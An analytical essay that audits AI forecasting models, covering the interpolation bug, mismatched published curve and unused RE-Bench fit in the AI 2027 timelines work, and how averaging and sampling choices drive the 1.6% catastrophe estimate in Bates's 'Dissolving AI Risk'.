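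In the branch with shrinking doublings, the fix had the opposite effect. The original curve fitted the record poorly and the corrected one fits it well. The forecasters attribute much of this to luck, because they had not tested the curve against the record before publication. "Had we tested it, we would have noticed and fixed the bug," they write. This is believable, since the multiplier drops below 1 so soon that even a short backcast would have shown it.

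The correction leaves a smaller problem. The multiplier of 1.1 compares research in early 2025 with research without AI, but the simulation applies it to the pace of 2024, when researchers already had some help from AI. The forecasters estimate that the multiplier was between about 1.03 and 1.08 during 2024, so the starting pace should have been a little lower. They changed this in their next model.

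### Separating the bug from the full revision

The forecasters had advertised a bounty for criticism of the model, and they paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson, another outside reader. After they addressed both critics' points, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes reflect the whole revision, most of which was unrelated to the bug.

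In May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland made a set of changes that moved the median by 18 months, to February 2029. Johnson suggested or inspired all of them, though he did not necessarily endorse the result.

| Change made in May 2025 | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research effort | 13 months later |
| Shrinking doublings become more likely as the horizon grows | 5 months later |
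| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Software's starting share raised from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shrink | 1 month later |
| New assumptions about growth in labour and computing power | None |

The separate effects add up to 21 months instead of 18. Lifland estimated each from 5,000 simulations and warned that the estimates were not precise to within a month or two. The changes can also interact, so their effects need not add up exactly.

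The biggest change is in how the model converts research into progress. In the April version, doubling the speed of research on algorithms doubled the speed of algorithmic progress. In the May version, each doubling of the total research effort to date brings the same amount of progress, so later advances take more work. This is a better specification if ideas become harder to find, but the April code computed what its authors intended here. The other changes in the table also revise assumptions or inputs.

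The May update still contained the bug. The median moved another nine months between that update and the final version, the same amount that fixing the bug moves it in the original model. By that measure, the bug accounts for about a third of the 27-month shift. The forecasters don't give a separate figure for how much it contributed to the fall from 55% to 30%.

A nine-month shift is small compared with Lifland's original 80% interval, which ran from October 2025 to 2039. But the correction alone moves the median out of 2027, the year in the scenario's title. It matters less for Lifland's overall view, because he allowed for factors outside the model and already gave 2030 as his median. The more complex of the two models, which he weighted more heavily, contained the same interpolation.

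The speed-ups as a whole affect the forecast much more than the error in them does. When titotal switched them off in the more complex model, Lifland's median moved four years later. The successor, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models did, largely because AI speeds up research less in the new model before that point.

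### An arrival date that hardly depends on today's AI

titotal's other main objection concerned the branch with shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … + T(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α.

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/α. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, this gives the 45-month limit from the previous section, when the horizon becomes infinite. The starting horizon and the horizon required for a superhuman coder affect how close a run comes to the limit, but not the limit itself.

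The same relationship gives the horizon after t months of progress:

horizon = starting horizon × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6).

At 45 months the formula divides by zero, and beyond that it has no meaning. When titotal used it to find the horizon in 2030, the answer was a complex number. The program avoids this problem because it calculates the time needed for a given number of doublings, and that time is always less than 45 months.

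The consequences are clearest if the starting horizon changes from 15 minutes to one millisecond, which adds almost 20 doublings.

| Starting horizon | First doubling | Later doublings | Months of progress to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.5 months | Same length | 73 |
| 1 millisecond | 4.5 months | Same length | 162 |
| 15 minutes | 4.5 months | 10% shorter each time | 37 |
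| 1 millisecond | 4.5 months | 10% shorter each time | 44 |
| 1 millisecond | 36 months | 10% shorter each time | 354 |

The less capable AI needs more than seven extra years of progress with constant doublings, but only seven extra months with shrinking ones. titotal thought that such a curve required strong evidence and found the arguments for it weak. titotal also objected that the forecasters had fixed α at exactly 10%, even though the limit is very sensitive to it. Halving α to 5% would double the limit to 90 months.

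The full model is more sensitive to the starting horizon than this branch is. When a Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the branch with constant doublings took much longer. The objection is therefore strongest against the early part of the distribution, which consists largely of runs with shrinking doublings. Adding uncertainty about α in May moved the median by only a month, so it mattered less than titotal expected.

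The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. They think doublings become easier as AI becomes more capable, so a doubling time of 4.5 months applies to an AI with a 15-minute horizon. A much weaker AI would be earlier on the same curve, where doublings take longer. In the last row of the table, the first doubling takes 36 months, and the horizon needs about 26 years of progress to reach 15 minutes. From there, the forecast is the same as before. On this view, the forecast's insensitivity to the starting horizon is an artefact of changing only one of two linked inputs.

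This answers the millisecond example, but it also shows that the April model lacked a constraint its users needed. The program accepted any combination of starting horizon and doubling time, and the write-up did not warn that the two had to change together. Lifland accepted part of the criticism in the May update. He wrote that a much lower starting horizon should also reduce the probability of shrinking doublings, and he replaced the fixed probability with one that rises with the horizon.

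The finite limit is not a bug. Lifland and Jurkovic stated in April that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and the code computed the resulting sum, so a program without the limit would have been faulty. The limit also passes the check on relations between runs, because a lower starting horizon does give a later arrival date, if only slightly. The interpolation rule also matched its written description, but the author said he had meant something else, and the result contradicted a belief the forecasters had published. In contrast, the forecasters knew that their doubling rule implied a finite limit and chose to keep the rule.

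Whether they were right to keep it is a question for validation. Their main argument starts from METR's definition of a task's length as the time it takes humans. An AI that succeeds at least 80% of the time on every task humans can do, however long, has an infinite 80% horizon. If AI reaches that level after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. titotal doubted that it was reasonable to expect an infinite horizon. In April, the forecasters had been unsure whether AI would ever reach one, but by December they thought it likely and believed they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

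The argument supports an eventual rise to infinity, but not the specific curve in the model. Lifland tested the curve by estimating how hard it is to extend the horizon over different ranges, without first working out what his answers implied. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last, and comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. By these estimates, a constant 10% reduction makes growth accelerate too much at short horizons and too little at long ones. He tried several other functions but found none that was comparably simple and fitted his intuitions better, so he kept the same form for the next model, with a median reduction of 8% per doubling.

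## AI 2027: a published curve and text that did not match the code

The interpolation bug changed the output of the *AI 2027* simulation. The project also contained reporting errors that did not change the output but misled readers about where it came from. One of these errors affected the project's most widely shared graph of AI progress.

### A curve from outside the simulation

The website used a graph to explain why a superhuman coder might arrive in early 2027. It showed the 80% time horizons of past AI models and a dotted curve that continued the trend, with the caption "each doubling gets 15% easier". But titotal could not find the graph in the released code. Lifland confirmed that the simulation had not produced the curve and that he had meant it only as a rough picture of the model.

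The simulation uses a 10% reduction in its branch with shrinking doublings. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes the curve's 15% as a crude allowance for AI's help with research, which the curve otherwise left out. This is plausible given the arithmetic. With a 10% reduction, going from 15 minutes to Lifland's requirement of 20,000 hours takes 37 months of progress, and AI's help under the intended interpolation cuts that to about 24. With a 15% reduction and no help from AI, it takes 28. But the caption did not mention the substitution, and a reader who entered 15% in the simulation would have counted AI's help twice.

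The curve did not follow its caption either. Well after the critique, the forecasters found that their plotting code made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon, as they had intended. The logarithm counts doublings of the horizon. Counting from 4 seconds, it is 1 at 8 seconds, 2 at 16 seconds and 4 at 64 seconds, so it doubles between 8 and 16 seconds and again between 16 and 64 seconds. If the first of these steps takes 12 months, each later step takes 15% less time than the one before.

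| Step | Length of step | If the horizon doubles | If its logarithm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 | 12 months | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 2 | 10.2 months | 32 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 3 | 8.7 months | 64 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 7.4 months | 128 seconds | 73 hours |

The forecasters would have noticed a gap that large before publishing, but they had adjusted the curve to reach a superhuman coder at about the right date, which hid most of the error. The next table applies both rules between the same two points, a time horizon of 15 minutes at the end of February 2025 and one of 20,000 hours, reached 25 months later. As before, the logarithm is relative to 4 seconds.

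| Months after February 2025 | Intended rule | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 36 minutes | 51 minutes |
| 10 | 1.8 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 15 | 8 hours | 32 hours |
| 20 | 83 hours | 494 hours |
| 25 | 20,000 hours | 20,000 hours |

Under the intended rule, the doubling time falls from 4 months to about 0.3 months. Under the coded rule, it starts at 3 months and falls only to about 0.8, so its curve rises faster in 2025 and more slowly at the end. This agrees with the forecasters' own comparison, in which the published curve was at the edge of the range of simulated futures that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, while the corrected curve was well inside it.

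Changing the units exposes this kind of mistake, because the result of doubling a horizon's logarithm depends on whether the horizon is measured in seconds or minutes. Doubling the horizon itself gives the same result in either unit. In minutes, the logarithm of 8 seconds is negative, so doubling it makes the horizon shorter.

The plotting code also contained a smaller bug. It used the formula

y = e^(0.395 × t^1.15),

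where t is time and y rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon. The programmer had turned "15% easier" into an exponent of 1.15, which has a different effect. The second doubling of y takes 17% less time than the first, the third takes 7% less than the second, and the fourth only 4% less than the third. The forecasters say that this made little difference, because the logarithm doubles only a few times between 8 seconds and a few years.

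titotal had noticed a symptom of the main bug months earlier. Reading the graph by eye, the critic estimated that the horizon took about 18 months to go from 8 seconds to 16 and about 12 months to go from 16 to 30. That is a drop of a third. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the caption's rule gives about 15 months for the second and the coded rule about nine. titotal took the discrepancy as a sign that the curve might include AI's help with research.

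The plotted data also had mistakes. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and it omitted OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters told titotal that these two models' horizons were too short to be meaningful. titotal was unconvinced because the graph included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was 8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for GPT-3. A later version added both models, which made the fit look worse even though the forecasters had adjusted the curve.

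### Judging new models against the wrong curve

Soon after the scenario appeared, METR published time horizons for new OpenAI models. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, took them as support for one of its predictions, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* that the models "land on the faster curve we predicted". Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, said it was far too early to call. titotal objected that a match with this curve was no evidence for the scenario's model, because the model had not produced the curve.

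In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, read the same curve as predicting four hours by the end of the year and called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the model. One of the forecasters apologised for the simplified curve and accepted that it was reasonable to judge them on it. The forecaster also plotted simulated futures from the real model, selected for early arrival and shrinking doubling times, and argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict them. Fixing the interpolation bug made these simulations match GPT-5 slightly less well.

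The example above suggests that GPT-5's result could do little to distinguish the two rules. At the end of July 2025, the horizon is 51 minutes under the coded rule and 36 under the intended one. GPT-5's horizon was below both, but a reply to tdko gave its 95% interval as 8 to 65 minutes, which includes both values.

The forecasters' main defence, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, is that the wrong curve made their case look weaker ("We understated our case"). The real model's central trajectory was lower in 2025 than the published curve, so the OpenAI results in the spring would have looked more impressive beside it.

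The forecasters are right that a lower curve makes the same result look better. But they had picked the central trajectory from simulated futures in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Matching it is evidence for early arrival only if simulated futures with later arrival had noticeably shorter horizons in the same months. The forecasters did not make that comparison, though they described the spring results as minor evidence, mostly about how fast horizons were doubling and not about whether the doubling time was shrinking. In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project compared a broader set of the scenario's predictions with events and estimated that progress was running at about 70–90% of the predicted pace.

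### A fit that the simulation never used

The other mismatch concerned the more complex of the two timelines models. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the project, describes a two-step method. The forecasters first estimate when AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and then estimate how long everything else will take. Saturation means an average score of 1.5, which Lifland and Jurkovic considered roughly the level of the best human.

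*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the April 2025 write-up, extrapolates the scores by fitting a logistic curve to the record score over time. A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. Nobody knew the ceiling, so the write-up draws it from a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The fit predicts saturation in 2026. The write-up then lists an 80% interval for each forecaster.

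| Forecast of saturation | 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Logistic fit | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

The simulation draws its dates from the forecasters' intervals. titotal found that each forecaster had set their interval as an input, and that no function in the code used the RE-Bench data. According to titotal, the saturation calculation was done and then discarded.

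titotal first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up, partly because the forecasters had supposedly left the saturation dates out of their table of inputs. In fact, they had listed them in the part about RE-Bench, and titotal had looked only in a later summary. titotal added a correction and apologised for the word "falsehood", but still thought the text implied that the fit fed into the simulation.

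The forecasters agree that the text was unclear but deny that it was false. They point out that they had published the intervals, and that two forecasters could not have obtained different intervals from the same fit. They also defend using judgement, saying that Lifland thought the fit understated the uncertainty. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they have since added a sentence describing the dates as "informed by but not only derived from" the fit.

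The forecasters are right that the April text was not false, since a careful reader could have found the intervals in it, but it did not explain them properly. The only stated reason for departing from the fit was that no new record score had appeared in early 2025, so the fit probably overestimated the pace slightly. This would justify expecting saturation later than the fit predicts, but Jurkovic's interval starts and ends earlier than the fit's.

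The forecasters also claimed that changing the ceiling made little difference to the fit. titotal replied that this was true only for the ceilings they had tried, from 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, the score never reaches 1.5. The forecasters' normal distribution puts the ceiling below 1.5 in about 2% of draws, so those draws have no saturation date. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic limited the claim to the range they had tested. None of this affected the published arrival dates because the simulation never used the fit. The forecasters later largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no clear purpose, blamed time pressure, and dropped it from their next model.

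### Matching figures and text to the program

Publishing only figures that the released code generates is the simplest way to prevent a mismatch between a curve and the model. The project was already set up for this. *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the repository by Jurkovic and Lifland, reads inputs from a parameter file and saves its results in a folder of figures. Lifland had planned to replace the sketched curve with a real trajectory but ran out of time. After titotal complained, Lifland plotted the curve over simulated futures that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, which he could have done before publication, and agreed that the curve was not representative.

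Anyone who reruns the code should also get the same figure. titotal noticed that the program seemed to take its starting date from the computer's clock, in which case the same inputs could give a different answer on another day. Authors can avoid this by fixing the starting date and random seed, and recording which version of the code produced each figure.

A script with the wrong formula will reproduce the wrong curve, so a reviewer still has to compare the figure with its caption. For this figure, the reviewer only needs to read off the dates of three successive doublings and calculate how much the doubling time shrinks. If it shrinks by a third and the caption gives 15%, either the curve or the caption is wrong.

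A script can also fill in the numbers in the paper's text, tables and captions from the values the simulation uses, so that nobody can update the paper or the code and forget the other. An author who wants 15% in a sketch and 10% in the simulation then has to enter two separate values, which is a good time to explain why they differ.

Comparing the published intervals with the code would not have caught the RE-Bench problem, because they matched. To find it, a reviewer has to look for the line of code that uses the result of each calculation the write-up describes. Readers who rebuild the model from the text will run into the same problem, because the program needs a saturation date and the write-up gives two sources for it, a fit and a set of intervals. They should write down their questions before they open the original code, because once they know what the program does, they may not notice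 that the text allows another reading.

Rebuilding a model can also reveal misleading labels. The forecasters called one branch exponential because its doubling time stays constant, but a reader who plotted the rebuilt model would see that each doubling takes less calendar time than the last once AI's help is included. Lifland and Jurkovic have since added that the label applies before they take AI's help into account.

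### Checking the critique and the reply

Critics' graphs need the same checks. When the forecasters tried to reproduce titotal's backcast, the branch with constant doubling times matched past horizons much better than in titotal's version, and the one with shrinking doubling times matched slightly worse. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* attributes the difference to a problem in titotal's calculation. The backcast still pointed to a real bug. Titotal had also published the plotting code and asked Lifland to check a draft for factual errors.

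Another of titotal's graphs compared the complex model's horizons directly with METR's measurements, although the two are defined differently. The model measures tasks by how long they take top experts, and METR's testers were less expert. The forecasters estimate that a fair comparison would raise the model's curves by a factor of about five. They had not made the difference clear in the write-up, so titotal could hardly have known to adjust for it.

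*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* miscounts the months in a footnote on how quickly the horizon doubled between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 15 minutes, and GPT-5, which it puts at 26 minutes. The footnote gives a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude's release in February 2025, and about four months counting from 1 April, when the forecasters say they published the model. Four months would fit the faster trend, but the calculation allows only 3.2 months between 1 April and GPT-5's release on 7 August. The actual gap is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of about 5.3 months.

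## "Dissolving AI Risk": how sampling and averaging choices set a catastrophe estimate

A program can do what its author describes and still produce a headline number that readers have good reason to doubt. Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used a survey and a spreadsheet to estimate that out-of-control AI has a 1.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. Averaging the same simulated results differently gives 9.6%. Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker whose own estimate was 15%. The fund regarded a figure below 7% as a major change from that estimate, so the choice of average determined whether the essay supported one. Open Philanthropy, another funder, gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in a 2023 contest, but its judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

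### Six steps to a catastrophe

The spreadsheet's structure is based on Carlsmith's (2021) report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The report divides the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
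| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying conditional probabilities in this way is exact and does not require the steps to be independent, but the right probabilities are hard to supply. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier steps coming true, which would make their probabilities for later steps too low. Many people also avoid probabilities close to 100%, so an argument with more steps tends to give a smaller product. Someone who never goes above 90% cannot get more than 35% from ten steps. Since a catastrophe could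 happen without all six steps, the product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe.

Carlsmith tried pessimistic and optimistic values for the steps and got results from about 1% to 40%. A version with three steps also gave about 5%, though he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. By May 2022, he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### A method from the search for aliens

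Bates's way of handling uncertainty comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that it ought to contain other civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets with life. Most estimates use a single best guess for each factor.

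Sandberg and colleagues show the danger with an invented example. The chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. With every factor at its middle value of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a simulation draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

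They then applied the idea to published estimates of the real factors. The program picked one estimate at random for each of the seven factors, multiplied them and repeated this many times. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, and 30% were below one.

In the invented example, the expected number of civilisations is still 100 under uncertainty, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. A few simulated galaxies with thousands of civilisations balance the many with hardly any. The uncertainty matters because the question is whether there are any civilisations at all. If the expected number is N, the probability of an empty galaxy is about e⁻ᴺ, and Sandberg and colleagues define the overall probability as the arithmetic mean of e⁻ᴺ across the possible values of N.

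In Carlsmith's chain, the product of the step probabilities is already the probability of the outcome. Uncertainty about independent steps therefore spreads out the possible values of the product without changing its arithmetic mean.

### 5,000 mixed forecasts

Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps with two changes. Respondents assumed that advanced AI would be invented. They also estimated the probability that nobody would deliberately direct it to cause a catastrophe, because the Future Fund was asking about loss of control.

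To build a simulated forecast, the spreadsheet picks a random respondent's answer for the first step, another random respondent's answer for the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. It does this 5,000 times. About half of the forecasts are below 3%, and around 5% are 50% or higher.

Bates summarised these forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. Converting this mean back to a probability gives the 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 probabilities is about 9.6%.

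There are other ways to combine the same answers, and Bates calculated most of them for the essay or in reply to readers.

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers at each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix respondents, multiply, then average | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The essay presents the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty into account. But Bates got the higher figure by averaging before multiplying, and the lower one by averaging after. The order alone makes a large difference with the geometric mean of odds, but almost none with the arithmetic mean and mixed respondents, as the table shows.

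The close match between 9.7% and 9.6% is also evidence that the spreadsheet works. The two figures should differ only slightly because of missing answers and random error. For 5,000 forecasts with this mean, the standard error is at most 0.4 percentage points.

The order of averaging also hides an inconsistency in the survey. Bates asked respondents directly for the probability of catastrophe as well, and the average was 23.2%. The essay compares this with 18.7% and concludes that people's answers were consistent, but the 2.3% in the table is the fairer comparison, because it and the 23.2% are both geometric means of odds for whole forecasts. The respondents' direct estimates were about ten times as high as the products of their own steps. They may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, or fallen into the traps Carlsmith describes.

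### Whose answers belong together

Mixing respondents assumes that a person's answers to different questions are independent. If that were true, six answers from one person would be statistically the same as six answers from different people, and the last two rows of the table would agree apart from random error. A reader of the essay proposed this comparison as a test of independence.

The arithmetic mean is 17.3% when each respondent's answers are kept together and 9.6% when they are mixed with other respondents' answers, so mixing removes almost half of the estimated risk. Bates acknowledged that correlated answers might be lowering the result by about 50% but didn't think this invalidated it, given how uncertain the subject is. With only 42 respondents, some of the gap could be due to chance. To test this, Bates could shuffle the answers to each question among the respondents thousands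 of times and count how often the average of their products reaches 17.3%.

The lowest answers cluster in a way that chance would rarely produce. According to Bates, five respondents gave one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, for a total of 19. If those answers were scattered at random over 42 people and six questions, the expected number of people with three or more would be about 0.3, compared with the three observed.

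Mixing spreads these low answers among more forecasts, and one low answer is enough to make a product small. A high answer cannot offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

In another reader's example, an optimist assigns 10% to each of the six steps, which gives an overall probability of one in a million. A pessimist assigns 99% to each step, which gives 94%.

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
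|---|---|---|
| Average the answers at each step, then multiply | 2.6% | 21% |
| Multiply each forecaster's own answers, then average | 47% | 0.4% |
| Mix forecasters, multiply, then average | 2.6% | 0.1% |

There are 64 ways to choose a forecaster for each step. Only one takes all six answers from the pessimist, and the other 63 give estimates below 10%. Mixing the forecasts this way therefore gives little weight to the possibility that the pessimist is right about everything.

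That possibility matters if the two disagree because they have different pictures of how AI works. If the pessimist was wrong about the first step, it would make sense to trust him less about the other five. Mixing their answers makes sense only if each forecaster's errors at different steps are unrelated. Bates replied that a table showed few strong correlations between the survey answers, and that most of those involved whether it is hard to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. But many weak correlations in the same direction can add up over six steps, so comparing the whole products is a better test.

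### Which average is a probability?

The choice between 47% and 0.4% in the example depends only on which average is used and involves no mixing. If one of the two forecasters is right and there is no way to tell which, the rules of probability give the arithmetic mean. There is a 50% chance that the risk is 94% and a 50% chance that it is almost zero, so the overall risk is 47%.

Several critics made this argument in terms of bets. Suppose a gambler's chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability, and a bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which is how often the gambler would win over many such bets, and it makes each bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and a gambler who believed that figure would expect to lose $11 and turn the bet down. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also favours the arithmetic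 mean, using the example of two experts who put an event at 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

The geometric mean of odds has advantages for pooling opinions. It reflects the large difference in confidence between 99% and 99.99%, which an arithmetic mean barely registers. If new evidence should double everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. A weighted version also scored slightly better than the weighted arithmetic mean on 856 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

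The arguments for the geometric mean of odds apply best to people who have each considered all the evidence and reached an overall view, but the 5,000 mixed forecasts are not views that anyone holds. Pooling the respondents' answers at each step and then multiplying would be more natural, but it gives 18.7%, almost twelve times the headline 1.6%. Pooling the product of each respondent's own answers gives 2.3%, and pooling their direct estimates gives 23.2%. Preferring the geometric mean of odds is therefore not enough to justify 1.6%.

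Bates replied that any average throws away information and that the main finding was the shape of the distribution. Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean. Bates also argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that a funder should plan separately for low-risk and high-risk worlds instead of planning for an average of the two.

If the simulated forecasts do represent possible worlds, the headline estimate of 1.6% is too low. About 7.6% of the forecasts put the risk above 35%, so these worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total probability of catastrophe.

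It is also doubtful that each forecast represents the risk in one possible world. One person may think the outcome is like a coin toss, while another thinks controlling AI will turn out to be either easy or almost impossible, with equal probability. Both would answer 50%. The spread in the answers shows how much people disagree, which may differ from how much the risk varies between the worlds they consider possible.

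### What the author's checks could find

Bates ran more checks than many forecasters do and published the spreadsheet. One check varied each of Carlsmith's original estimates by at most 1% and reran the simulation. The results were almost the same as the product of the original estimates, as they should have been, because changing each of six inputs by 1% of its value changes their product by only about 6%.

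This is a version of the test that sets uncertainty to zero. It could have found a missing step or a multiplication error, but not a problem with either of the disputed choices, because when all the forecasts are nearly identical, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are nearly identical too, and it makes no difference whether the answers come from one respondent or six. The check does show what Bates intended, that the method does not create a skewed distribution out of nothing, but the dispute is about what the method does when the answers vary widely.

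Bates also repeated the simulation with only the self-described experts, and separately with estimates from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report. Both times, the distribution was again skewed towards low risk. Merging some steps to reduce the total to four made extremely low forecasts less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. All these runs still mixed respondents, so they could not show the effect of mixing.

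A reader asked what would happen without the most extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% at each step, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. A few very low answers had accounted for most of the gap between the headline estimate and the Future Fund's threshold.

### Answers of 100% and a root the computer could not take

Bates changed answers of 100% to 99% and answers of 0% to 1%, because 100% has infinite odds and 0% has odds of zero. Bates left the answers in between unchanged, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%, with odds of 999 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. Bates called this inelegant but thought it would not materially affect the results.

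That is probably true at the top of the scale, where replacing 99% with 99.9% raises a product by less than 1%. The replacement for zero matters more. Suppose one of the 42 respondents answers 0% at one step. About one in 42 simulated forecasts will use that answer, and if the replacement is 0.01% instead of 1%, each of those forecasts becomes 100 times smaller. This lowers the geometric mean by about 10%, because

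100^(−1/42) = 0.90.

If zeros were not replaced, a single forecast of zero would reduce the geometric mean of all 5,000 to zero. The arithmetic mean hardly depends on which small number replaces zero.

Bates could not get the computer to take the 5,000th root of the product of the odds and used an approximation instead. The root probably failed because the product is too small to store. With a geometric mean of 1.6%, multiplying 5,000 odds gives a number around 10⁻⁸⁹⁰⁰, and the smallest positive number an ordinary spreadsheet can handle is around 10⁻³⁰⁸. The running product would become zero after fewer than 200 forecasts.

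Averaging logarithms avoids this, as a reader pointed out:

geometric mean = exp((ln o₁ + ln o₂ + … + ln oₙ) / n),

where o₁ to oₙ are the odds. In the example with two forecasters, the odds are 0.000001 and 16.1, and their logarithms are −13.8 and 2.8. The average is −5.5, and exp(−5.5) is 0.004, or 0.4%. The same formula works for 5,000 forecasts because none of the logarithms is very large. Bates judged the approximation close enough to treat as correct, and a reviewer with the spreadsheet could confirm this in one cell.

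### Dependence and structure in other risk models

Later work shows that dependence can matter even without a survey. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity has four layers of protection. Technical barriers may keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, people may ban the necessary research, powerful AI may have harmless goals, or people may detect and disable dangerous systems. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

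Grossi objects that 50% is the wrong number for the last layer. Some methods of overseeing AI use other AI systems and work only if those systems have harmless goals, so they are useless once the third layer has failed. If half of the methods are of this kind, the chance that oversight fails rises to 75%, and the probability of doom rises to 9.4%. If a third of the methods depend on harmless AI, a third on a research ban and a third on neither, the probability of doom rises to 10.4%. Grossi describes the change from 6.25% to 9.4% as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is an increase of 50%.

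The formula is the same throughout, but the probability for each layer is not always conditional on the earlier layers having failed, which is the difficulty Carlsmith warned about. Models of catastrophic misuse have the same problem on a larger scale because they combine many more expert judgements. Unknown layers, by contrast, can lower the estimate. Four more layers, each with a 50% chance of failing, would reduce the original 6.25% to 0.4%.

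Bates later questioned the structure of the chain as well. He built a second model in which researchers might learn to control AI before a catastrophe happens, and the estimated risk of an out-of-control catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Bates held the probability of each step at its mean but still drew the dates at random from the survey answers, so the sampling method may have contributed to the change.

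The estimate also depends on whether the chain's steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. Carlsmith's model requires several things to go wrong, so one low answer makes the risk small. Some researchers think catastrophe is the default and several things must go right to prevent it. In a chain built on that view, one low answer would make survival unlikely, and the same method of mixing would favour high-risk worlds.

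### A disputed specification

From the published evidence, the 1.6% does not appear to come from an implementation error. Lifland said that the *AI 2027* code used a formula he had not intended. Bates, by contrast, described the sampling method and the average in the essay, named correlation as a weakness and later defended both choices. The agreement between 9.7% and 9.6% suggests that the spreadsheet samples and multiplies correctly. Bates also described the replacement of 0% and 100%, and only the approximate root remains unconfirmed. The comparison between 18.7% and 1.6% is closer to a reporting error, because the text attributes to uncertainty a change that comes from averaging at a different point.

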